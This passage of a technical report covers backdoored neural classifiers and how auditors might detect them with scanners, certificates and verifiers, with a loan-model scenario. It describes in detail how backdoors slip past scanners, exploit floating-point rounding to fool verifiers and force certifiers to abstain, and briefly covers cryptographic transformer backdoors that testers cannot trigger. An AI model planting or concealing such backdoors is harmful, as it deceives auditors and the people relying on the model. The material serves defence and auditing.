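The experiments covered three architectures and three image collections. The architectures were a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each of the nine combinations, the experimenters made ten backdoored models and ten reference models and gave them all to Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN. FeatureRE looks for triggers in a network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both there and in the image. Adding up the published rates gives these totals:

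| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged, out of 90 | Reference models flagged, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance. UNICORN seems to have done better, since a gap of 13 models would be unusual if it were guessing, but it missed more than two thirds of the backdoored models. The paper reports a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. That average ignores the direction of each gap, so with only ten pairs per combination, even a scanner that guessed would score above zero.

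The planter's pattern caused 93.5% to 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images to be classified as the chosen class. On traffic signs the success rate was between 60.8% and 75.0% and varied widely from run to run. The pattern could change each brightness value by up to 24/255, three times the usual benchmark radius of 8/255, so a certificate at the usual radius would not necessarily rule out the attack.

The backdoor also lowered accuracy, which gives an auditor a simpler test than any of the scanners. ResNet-18 scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10, and so did its reference model, but the backdoored version averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect and rejected everything below 85% would reject more than nine in ten backdoored models and almost no reference models. The theorem allows this gap because it only requires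 the gap to vanish as the layers grow, so it does not establish that the backdoor is hidden at this size. The test would be much less useful against the vision transformer, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

### Using directions the network already has

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* builds a backdoor from a direction the network already has instead of adding a new one. For example, a network that can tell ships from trucks has an internal direction that separates them. After training, the planter finds this direction, keeps its largest entries and adds a layer that strengthens the network's response along it. They then design an input pattern that pushes ships towards trucks. Finally, they merge the extra layer into the output layer so that the architecture looks normal.

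The experiments used ResNet18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue. They covered 16 pairs of source and target classes, with ten runs for each. The backdoor caused the models to classify between 85% and 100% of triggered images as the target class. Ordinary accuracy fell by at most three percentage points for the vision transformer. It fell further for ResNet18, for example from 94% to 89% on one CIFAR-10 pair and from 93% to 84% on one tissue pair.

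Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The experiment counted a detection only if the scanner identified the right class in at least half of the runs. The scanner also looks for a change that works on images in general, while these triggers were designed for a single source class, so a scanner built for such triggers might do better.

The same triggers often also worked on the clean models. Averaged over the 16 pairs, they succeeded 53% of the time on the clean models and 93% of the time on the backdoored ones. The backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood-cell types in the vision transformer, but only from 91% to 95% for cars and trucks. These triggers were designed for the backdoored models, so an outsider who designed triggers for the clean ones might succeed on them even more often. For some pairs, the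 planter may therefore gain little from the backdoor.

No proof shows that this backdoor is undetectable. The secret direction isn't random, and an auditor could estimate it from the model's own activations. The undetectability argument for random networks doesn't apply because it needs a known distribution of honest weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* conjectures that, for suitable settings, no practical test exists if the auditor has only one model and cannot train clean ones for comparison. The experiments are consistent with that conjecture, but the failure of a few defences doesn't rule out a better one. The sparse PCA backdoor has a proof of undetectability, but only relative to its noise-added reference and for sufficiently wide layers. The proof for the signature backdoor covers every efficient auditor who only queries the model.

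### Language models with triggers that testers cannot find

Before releasing a language model, testers search for prompts that elicit harmful behaviour. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues built backdoors meant to defeat this search. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, they compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that no efficient tester can trigger the backdoor even with full access to those weights.

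According to that account, the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. A tester who searches only for bad outputs will find nothing, however many prompts they try, but one who examines the weights may notice circuits that training would not normally produce, and can reject the model without knowing what the circuits do. An auditor who finds a signature verifier in an image classifier is in much the same position.

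### What European law asks for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, including adversarial examples, poisoned training data and tampering with pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the Act, so it would normally cover the bank's loan classifier.

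These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Testing can provide much of the evidence about adversarial examples, as long as the attackers have no key. It cannot show that a model is free of poisoning, because a scanner's clean result covers only the kinds of backdoor it can find. But Article 15 requires measures suited to the risks, not proof that no backdoor exists, so a bank might satisfy a regulator with thorough tests and still be using a model that contains Snoogle's backdoor. The wording about unauthorised third parties is also hard to apply, since Snoogle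 was authorised to train the model, but the applicants who buy its cleaned profiles were not authorised to manipulate it. A bank that distrusts its trainer would have to rely more on prevention, such as controlling how the model is trained.

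## Certificates computed from the weights, and certified training

An auditor who has the weights can calculate limits on the model's output over all permitted changes to an input at once, without searching for adversarial examples. If every output within those limits gives the same label, the input has a sound certificate. Attacks fail against the signature backdoor because nobody without the key can find a valid signature, but this calculation does not need to find one.

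### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with an interval. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes this method and shows how to train networks with it.

For an ℓ∞ radius ε, each entry of the input x can lie anywhere between ε below and ε above its original value. The auditor describes this box by its centre c, which is x itself, and a list r of half-widths, which all equal ε. A layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W and adds a list b turns these into

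c′ = Wc + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. The second formula assumes the worst case, in which every entry moves in whichever direction pushes the result furthest. For a layer of ReLU units, the auditor sets the negative ends of the intervals to zero and works out the new centres and half-widths. The last layer gives an interval for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the model's label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

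Each interval contains every value that its number can take, because this is true of the input box and each step preserves it. This argument uses only the weights and the rules of arithmetic. Apart from rounding errors, it therefore holds no matter who trained the network or on what data, even if someone chose the weights to deceive the auditor. Someone planting a backdoor can make the intervals too wide to be useful, but cannot make them exclude an output that the network produces.

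When an attack finds no adversarial example, that does not prove that none exists, even for an honestly trained network. Gowal and colleagues show this with an image of a handwritten eight. Projected gradient descent, run for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, found no adversarial example within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search found one, which the network classified as a two.

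### A backdoor with two inputs

Suppose a model approves a loan if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ is positive. At the input (1, 1) with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the sum has centre 2 and half-width 0.2, so it is at least 1.8 and the approval has a certificate. A planter now replaces f with

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 10 ReLU(20(x₁ − x₂) − 3)

At (1, 1) the ReLU unit receives −3 and returns zero, so g gives the same answer as f. The auditor repeats the calculation:

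1. The unit's input has centre −3 and half-width 20 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.1 = 4, so it lies between −7 and 1.
2. The unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. The lower bound on g is 1.8 − 10 × 1 = −8.2.

The bound is negative, so the auditor refuses the certificate. The refusal is correct because g(1.1, 0.9) = 2 − 10 = −8.

Random testing would probably catch this backdoor too. The label flips where x₁ − x₂ exceeds about 0.16, which is a triangle in one corner that covers 2% of the square. A hundred random points would have an 87% chance of hitting it. The fast gradient sign method would miss it, because the ReLU unit is inactive around (1, 1) and the gradient there comes only from the x₁ + x₂ term. The attack therefore moves to (0.9, 0.9), where g is 1.8.

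The planter can defeat random testing by requiring several such conditions at once. Take a model with 20 inputs, all equal to 1, grouped into ten pairs, and give each pair its own ReLU unit like the one above. The model still adds up the first pair, but the planter subtracts ten times the smallest of the ten units' outputs. A few more ReLU units can compute this minimum. The label flips only if all ten pairs meet the condition. A random point has a probability of about 0.02¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷, of doing so, so a tester who tried a million points a second would need about 3,000 years on average. The auditor still needs only one pass of intervals through the network. The smallest of ten numbers between 0 and 1 can be as large as 1, so the lower bound is again −8.2.

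The signature check is a much harder condition of the same kind. If a valid signature exists within the radius, every sound bound must allow for it, so the auditor will refuse the certificate.

### Tighter bounds

Interval bounds do not account for how the numbers inside a network depend on each other. Suppose an honest developer's network computes f, but also adds 10 ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) and then subtracts the same amount, which leaves every output unchanged. The amounts added and subtracted each lie between 8 and 12, but the interval calculation treats them as independent, so it allows their difference to be anything from −4 to 4. The lower bound at (1, 1) falls from 1.8 to −2.2, and the auditor refuses to certify a robust model.

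Linear relaxation avoids much of this waste by bounding each unit with linear functions of its input instead of fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. If z is never negative, ReLU(z) is simply z. That is the case in the honest network above, so the two extra terms cancel and the bound returns to 1.8. For the backdoored g, the unit's input lies between −7 and 1, which gives ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 7)/8. Substituting this yields g ≥ −24x₁ + 26x₂ − 5, whose lowest value in the square is −8. This is exactly the true minimum of g. The tighter method rescues the honest network and still refuses the backdoored one.

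If a linear bound is inconclusive, the auditor can choose a ReLU unit whose input might be positive or negative and examine the two cases separately. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. In the example, g is at least 1.8 when the unit is inactive and can fall to −8 when it is active. Repeating this process, called branch and bound, eventually settles every unit and gives an exact answer. However, k undecided units can lead to 2ᵏ cases, so fifty units could require about 10¹⁵.

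### Why exact verification is hard

No method is likely to avoid this explosion for every network. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies the problem of deciding whether some permitted input leads to a specified kind of output, such as a different label. It repairs flaws in an earlier proof that this problem is NP-complete, and shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check (here, by running the network on a proposed adversarial example), and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm solves them all.

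One can see why finding it is hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, called 3-SAT, has a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and asks whether any choice of true and false values meets them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

returns 0 if this condition holds and 1 if it fails. The sum of one such unit per condition is 0 exactly when all of them hold. Values between 0 and 1 would allow cheating, but ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is 0 or 1, so two more units for each variable can rule them out. An efficient exact verifier could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Proving that no adversarial example exists is the mirror image of finding one, and is just as hard.

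This applies to the worst networks, and verifiers often do well on others. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact solver for ReLU networks and tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying the system's 300-unit networks originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The annual competition now includes the same problems, with a limit of about two minutes each. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them by proving that the property held and the rest by finding a counterexample.

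### Training with the bound as the loss

A verifier does best on networks that someone has trained to suit it. Gowal and colleagues do this by adding the interval bound to the training loss:

L = κ ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, z is the list of scores for the original input, and y is the correct label. The list ẑ holds the worst scores the intervals allow, the lowest for the correct label and the highest for the others. Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ to one half as the radius grows. The network adapts to the crude bound, so the intervals become much tighter than on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, this training method raised the best certified accuracy from 21.8% to 32.0%.

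*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that tighter relaxations certify more inputs on ordinarily trained networks but often give worse results when used for training. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), which draws on earlier work, tighter bounds make the loss jump and bend as the weights change, so gradient descent struggles to find good weights.

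The pattern does not always hold. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the leading methods with the same network and careful tuning. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the interval bound on the final output, certified 32.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 35.3% for plain intervals. At 2/255, however, it certified slightly more than plain intervals, 57.1% against 56.0%.

Most recent methods mix the interval bound with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and trains it to classify the resulting images correctly. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the worst image that an attack finds. These losses are no longer true upper bounds on the robust loss, but this doesn't weaken the final certificates. A sound verifier computes those after training, so the auditor doesn't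 need to know which loss the developer used.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack term in the loss with one for matching a teacher network. They first train the teacher adversarially, then train a second network so that its outputs on attacked images match the teacher's outputs on the clean versions. An interval bound keeps the second network certifiable.

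Networks trained with mixed losses take more computation to verify. Mao and colleagues found that at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had interval bounds much looser than the best possible ones, so intervals alone would probably certify few of their inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images across six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Those timeouts alone took nearly 35 days of computing.

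### Networks with a built-in limit

Some developers instead design the network so that a certificate is almost free. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the network approves when f(x) is positive, and K is at least as large as this constant, then no change of ℓ₂ length below

|f(x)| / K

can alter the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a certificate costs only a single run of the network.

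Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but usually a very loose one. Ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, although a layer may not stretch the same distances as the one before it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them. Between these matrices, the network shifts parts of the image sideways or up and down and takes the absolute values of some numbers. None of these steps can increase a distance, so K is 1 however deep the network is.

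The certificate depends on the matrices being orthogonal, so an auditor should not take the trainer's word for it. A planter could deliver a network with the right architecture and one matrix that stretches a secret direction a thousandfold. The auditor can check by computing the largest stretching factor of each matrix, which needs to be done only once. Small departures from orthogonality just reduce the certified radius. For example, a hundred layers that each stretch distances by up to 0.1% would raise K to about 1.1.

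### What certified networks can do today

The table gives some of the strongest recent results. The ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ rows are not directly comparable because they cover different changes to the input. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, TinyImageNet has 200, and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Images | Norm and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Seven layers, MTL-IBP (Ladner and colleagues) | 83.5% | 66.0% |
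| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Seven layers, with a teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Seven layers, with a teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet, a Lipschitz-constrained design (Melis and colleagues) | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Seven wide layers, MTL-IBP (Ladner and colleagues) | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
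| CIFAR-10 | ℓ₂, 108/255 | The same LipNeXt network (Hu and colleagues) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ₂, 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, trained for the larger radius (Hu and colleagues) | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Certificates come with a large loss of accuracy at the usual benchmark radius of 8/255. The best certified network in the table has a standard accuracy of 54.8% and a certified accuracy of 40.4%, while the leading model in Carlini's copy of the leaderboard had a standard accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07%. For ReLU networks, certified accuracy at this radius has risen by less than four percentage points since 2018, when it was 32.0%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at this radius.

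Certified training reduces accuracy less at smaller radii. Mao and colleagues report that the same kind of seven-layer network reaches 91.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, so training for a certificate at 2/255 lowers accuracy by about eight points. LipNeXt scores 92.7% on unaltered images, although its largest CIFAR-10 networks also needed synthetic training images.

These small radii are still large enough to exclude the image version of the signature backdoor, which needs changes of at most 1/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.089 in ℓ₂ (the ℓ₂ radius of 36/255 is 0.141).

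### Checking a bought model

The buyer can use certificates to estimate what share of inputs a backdoor could affect. They draw n fresh inputs with known labels from the population that the model will serve, and count the number k that the model classifies correctly and for which a sound verifier gives a certificate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, then says that with probability at least 1 − δ the true certified accuracy is at least

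k/n − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Suppose 600 of 1,000 loan profiles pass. For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and the square root is about 0.048, so the true certified accuracy is at least 55%. A backdoor within the certified radius can work on at most 45% of applicants. With only 100 profiles and the same pass rate, the guaranteed certified accuracy would fall to 45%.

This calculation makes no assumption about the planter's skill or honesty, but the sample must be independent of the model. A public test set is not good enough, because a planter who knows it can make the network certifiable on those inputs and leave the backdoor working elsewhere. The buyer should draw the sample after the trainer hands over the final weights. A buyer who tests 20 models and keeps the best should also divide δ by 20, which lowers the guarantee in the example to about 54%.

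The bank can also run the verifier on every incoming application. To do this, it doesn't need to know the correct decision, because the certificate concerns only whether a nearby profile would get a different decision. It also doesn't need to assume that future applicants resemble the sample. Checking each application protects individual decisions, whereas the sampling bound gives only an overall share.

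The computation required determines which certificates are practical at run time. Interval bounds and Lipschitz certificates add little computation to each decision, but branch and bound may take many minutes for a single input. A bank that uses only interval bounds on a network trained with a mixed loss should expect a much lower certification rate than the published ones, which come from complete verifiers. It could run interval bounds on every application and use branch and bound only for those left uncertified.

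### What a refusal means

A refusal means only that the verifier has not proved robustness. The input may have a natural adversarial example, a planted one or none. Honest networks are often refused even when there is none, because the bound is too loose or the verifier runs out of time. Melis and colleagues compared their certifiable student networks with the adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 72.4% of images and the student on 68.4%. Certified accuracy was approximately zero for the teacher and 65.1% for the student.

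The zero is extrapolated from a small sample. Mao and colleagues report the same result for ten adversarially trained networks. They tried the first ten test images for each network and certified none within 1,000 seconds per image. For one network, ten failures are compatible with a true certifiable share as high as a quarter. The same outcome on all ten networks makes a share near zero much more plausible, although several were tested on the same images.

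Two networks that give identical outputs can differ in how hard they are to verify, as the example of adding and subtracting a ReLU term showed. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool called Relusplitter systematically rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify, by making more of its ReLU units undecided. The competition used such networks as test problems. An auditor who took every refusal to certify as proof of a backdoor would reject a rewritten network that behaves exactly like one without a backdoor.

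A complete verifier sometimes returns an adversarial example instead of a refusal, but this doesn't prove there is a backdoor either, since honest networks have adversarial examples too. On a network with the signature backdoor, the verifier could return a planted example only by forging a signature, so it will run out of time unless it finds a natural adversarial example first. Verification also timed out on 14.3% of images for one of the honest networks in the competition.

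A refusal to certify is much more informative if the seller promised a certifiable model. The bank can require in the contract that at least 60% of fresh profiles receive a certificate at a stated radius, and reject the model if they don't, without having to prove that Snoogle planted anything. Without such a clause, the auditor can train a few networks with the same certified method and compare results. If 65% of profiles receive certificates on those networks and none do on the bought model, the gap needs an explanation, which could be a different training method.

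### What remains open to a planter

The planter can still target inputs that have no certificate, and current methods leave many of them. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best method in the table fails to certify a correct prediction for about 60% of images. Honestly trained networks also tend to lack certificates on the same inputs. Mao and colleagues trained one network with each of six certified training methods and tested them on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.3, all six networks were certified on 9,180 images and none was certified on 452. If the failures were independent, there would be almost no images on which all six failed.

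A planter could confine a backdoor to those difficult images, and the share of certified inputs would then look normal. The added circuit must not loosen the bounds around easy images, so the verifier must be able to prove that the circuit stays inactive there.

An attacker can also use larger changes, such as the pattern in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. None of the certificates in the table would cover that pattern at full strength.

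Most large models have no useful certificates. LipNeXt shows that a network with two billion parameters can have them, but at an ℓ₂ radius of 1 the network certifies fewer than a quarter of ImageNet images, and it misclassifies most unaltered ones. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but it was used in only 18 problems, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel. The two vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though the permitted change was only 1/255.

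None of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a large language model. The competition's sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters and take as input 30 numbers that a separate, much larger model computes from the text. The certificate covers a box of values for those numbers but not the model that produces them, so a planter who controls that model could still put a backdoor in it.

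## How a certificate for a hostile model can be wrong or withheld

Interval bounds hold no matter who chose the weights, except for rounding errors, which a dishonest trainer can exploit. The bounds assume that the network calculates with real numbers, but the bank's computer uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. This hardly matters for an honest network, but a dishonest trainer can build a network whose label depends on the rounding, and its certificates may then be false. The trainer can also leave the certificates true but make the certifier refuse to certify inputs that it would normally accept.

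### A switch made of rounding errors

Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits. It rounds 10,000 + 1 to 10,000, because 10,001 has five digits. So

(10,000 + 1) − 10,000 = 0

(10,000 − 10,000) + 1 = 1

Real computers keep about 16 digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision, so the same thing happens with larger numbers, such as 10¹⁷ in double precision. Different processors and programs can add the same numbers in different orders.

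Someone planting a backdoor can build a switch from the fact that a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. When a trigger is present, one unit of the network adds three numbers: a huge number, its negative, and 1. The result is 1 if the computer adds the 1 last, but 0 if it first adds the 1 to one of the huge numbers, because rounding removes the 1. The rest of the network changes the label whenever the unit returns 1. If the deployed network adds the 1 last and the verifier doesn't, the verifier calculates that the switch is always off.

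In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used such a switch against MIPVerify, a complete verifier that in theory gives an exact answer whenever it finishes. MIPVerify translates the network into an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver, whose order of calculation is hard to control. On a small test network, it missed the switch in all 8,500 variants with each of three solvers. The huge weights were easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread them over 20 or 50 extra layers of ordinary-looking weights. All three solvers still missed the switch in more than nine out of ten of these networks.

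They then added a backdoor to a robustly trained classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every ordinary image, so brightening it by 0.1 makes the network misclassify any image it would otherwise get right. MIPVerify reported an error rate under attack of 4.38% within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the same as before the backdoor was added, although the true rate was now 100%.

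An ordinary audit would have caught this backdoor, because about half of all random changes within the radius brighten the pixel enough to trigger it. But if the backdoor activated only on inputs that passed a signature check, both the attacks and the verifier might miss it.

Zombori and colleagues propose a defence that takes little computation: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. After the change, the two huge numbers no longer cancel, and the remainder is far larger than 1. In about half of all cases the remainder is negative and the switch stays permanently off; otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can detect it. MIPVerify then exposed the backdoor on 98.3% of test images. The buyer can also deploy the altered network, which is safe if the noise has disabled the switch. The defence targets this attack,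 and they conjecture that other numerical attacks are possible.

### Why tests on honest networks are not enough

Rounding can also make certificates false for honestly trained networks, but mainly on inputs that barely pass verification. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took 32 images from each of two collections and dimmed each one until MIPVerify could only just certify the network as robust on it. They then searched for adversarial examples within the certified radius, using five standard ways of running the network's convolutional layers, and found them in 82 of 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images.

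CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds, did better on these images. It certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits and none of the dimmed versions, because its bounds are loose enough to leave a safety margin. That margin did not protect it from a hostile network built by Jia and Rinard. CROWN proved that a certain unit in the network always stays off, but Jia and Rinard found permitted inputs that turned the unit on in all five implementations.

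The same contrast appears in a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own. Tobler and colleagues wrote a program that calculates Lipschitz certificates using exact fractions, and formally proved it correct for networks that use real arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested it on three honestly trained image classifiers. A search found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less, and none for any test image at the standard ℓ₂ radii, which are between 0.141 and 0.3.

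Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the handwritten-digit network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and it does not change the Lipschitz constant. But single-precision numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the output has much larger rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced at least 204 false certificates for images of clothes (2.5% of that network's certificates) and at least 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

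Someone who plants a backdoor could also make its activation depend on how a particular machine does arithmetic. The network would be robust in real arithmetic and might behave well on a bank's test server, but change its labels on the processors that serve customers. A verifier that correctly analyzes the network in real arithmetic would certify it, and tests on the server would seem to confirm the certificate.

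The earlier proof that certificates expose white-box undetectable backdoors requires a certifier that is sound even for hostile networks. A certifier that ignores rounding is sound for the real-number version of a network, but the bank runs the floating-point version. Success on honest networks doesn't show that the certifier is sound for the floating-point version of a hostile one.

### Repairs and what they cost

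The most direct repair is to include rounding errors in the bounds. When a computer adds n numbers, in any order, the total error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of a single operation, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision. For the three numbers 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1, this gives about 44. A verifier that allows for the error must treat the result as anything from −43 to 45. It can no longer rule out that the switch turns on, so it refuses the certificate.

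Murray applies this idea to Lipschitz certificates. The network's margin at an input must exceed the Lipschitz constant times the radius, plus a separate bound on rounding errors throughout the ball. A larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the attacks had shown to be false, and it takes milliseconds per image. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of them. In Murray's tests, GPUPoly, an older verifier that allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks in single precision because its rounding allowances were too large. The comparison covers only fully connected networks, all of them far smaller than the largest networks with Lipschitz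 certificates.

Another option is to fix the exact program, including the order of every addition, and verify that. The certificate then lapses whenever the bank changes its software or processors. Verifying the program is also difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general program verifiers did on 912 problems with neural network code. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 375, but wrongly reported a violation in 69 cases. ESBMC, in its best configuration, made no mistakes but solved only 162 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring up to 27 false properties true.

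Integer networks avoid floating-point rounding errors because computers add whole numbers exactly, in any order, as long as the totals don't become too large to store. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate results to fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error. They noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for such networks than for ordinary ones. The buyer must also verify the integer network, since a certificate for the original floating-point version may not hold for it.

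Formal proofs can remove programming errors from a verifier, but a correct proof about real arithmetic still permits false certificates in practice, as Tobler and colleagues' certifier shows. Murray used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove the theory with rounding included. However, the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program without such a proof, so an auditor has to trust that it implements the theory correctly. Exact solvers could remove the numerical errors in MIPVerify, but Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow, and the solvers' results would hold only for a network that also computes exactly.

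### Backdoors that make a certifier abstain

Even with a certifier that has none of these faults, the bank needs a fallback, such as a loan officer, for inputs the certifier refuses. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) presents backdoors that make the certifier refuse any image with a small white square in the corner.

In one version, the attacker trains the network to be certifiable on clean images and uncertifiable on images with the square. In the other, the attacker only poisons the data, by adding images with the square and random labels that make up about 1% of the training set. The network can't learn a stable answer for such images, so the certifier usually fails on them. The table gives results for handwritten digits. An image counts as certified there if its predicted label provably stays the same within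 the radius, whether or not that label is correct.

| Attack | Victim's training method | ℓ∞ radius | Clean images certified | Images with the square certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker trains the network | None | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Poisoned data | Ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Poisoned data | Certified | 0.02 | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Poisoned data | Certified | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |

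The network in the first row still correctly classified 98.6% of the images with the square, so checking its accuracy on those images would not have revealed the attack. In the last row the poisoning failed to block certification, but networks with certified training correctly classified only 8.8% of the images with the square, averaged over five radii, so many of the certified labels were wrong. On traffic signs, at a radius of 0.005, poisoning cut the certified share from 82.2% for clean images to 40.8% for images with the square.

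Lorenz and colleagues tested three defences of the time. Removing the least active units from one layer of an ordinarily trained network raised the certified share of images with the square from 15.6% to at most 38.0%. Neural Cleanse found nothing because these triggers don't lead to any particular class, and the third defence, another scanner, failed for the same reason.

The damage from forced refusals depends on how the bank handles the applications that the certifier refuses. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and the certifier normally refuses 10%, loan officers review 100. If 500 applicants add a trigger that always forces a refusal, the officers have to review 550. If the bank reduces their workload by letting the model decide some of these cases, it gives up its protection against cleaned profiles.

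Lorenz and colleagues call for guarantees on how often an attacker can force a refusal. Some certificates already provide such a guarantee against small triggers. Moving an input by a distance δ reduces its Lipschitz-certified radius by at most δ, so an input certified at twice the required radius stays certified at the required radius after any change up to that radius. Interval bounds have the same property, because the smaller box around the changed input lies inside the larger box around the original. The bank can measure how many profiles pass at double the radius. Small triggers cannot force refusals on those profiles, but large ones like the white square still can.

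### Poisoning that shrinks the certified radius

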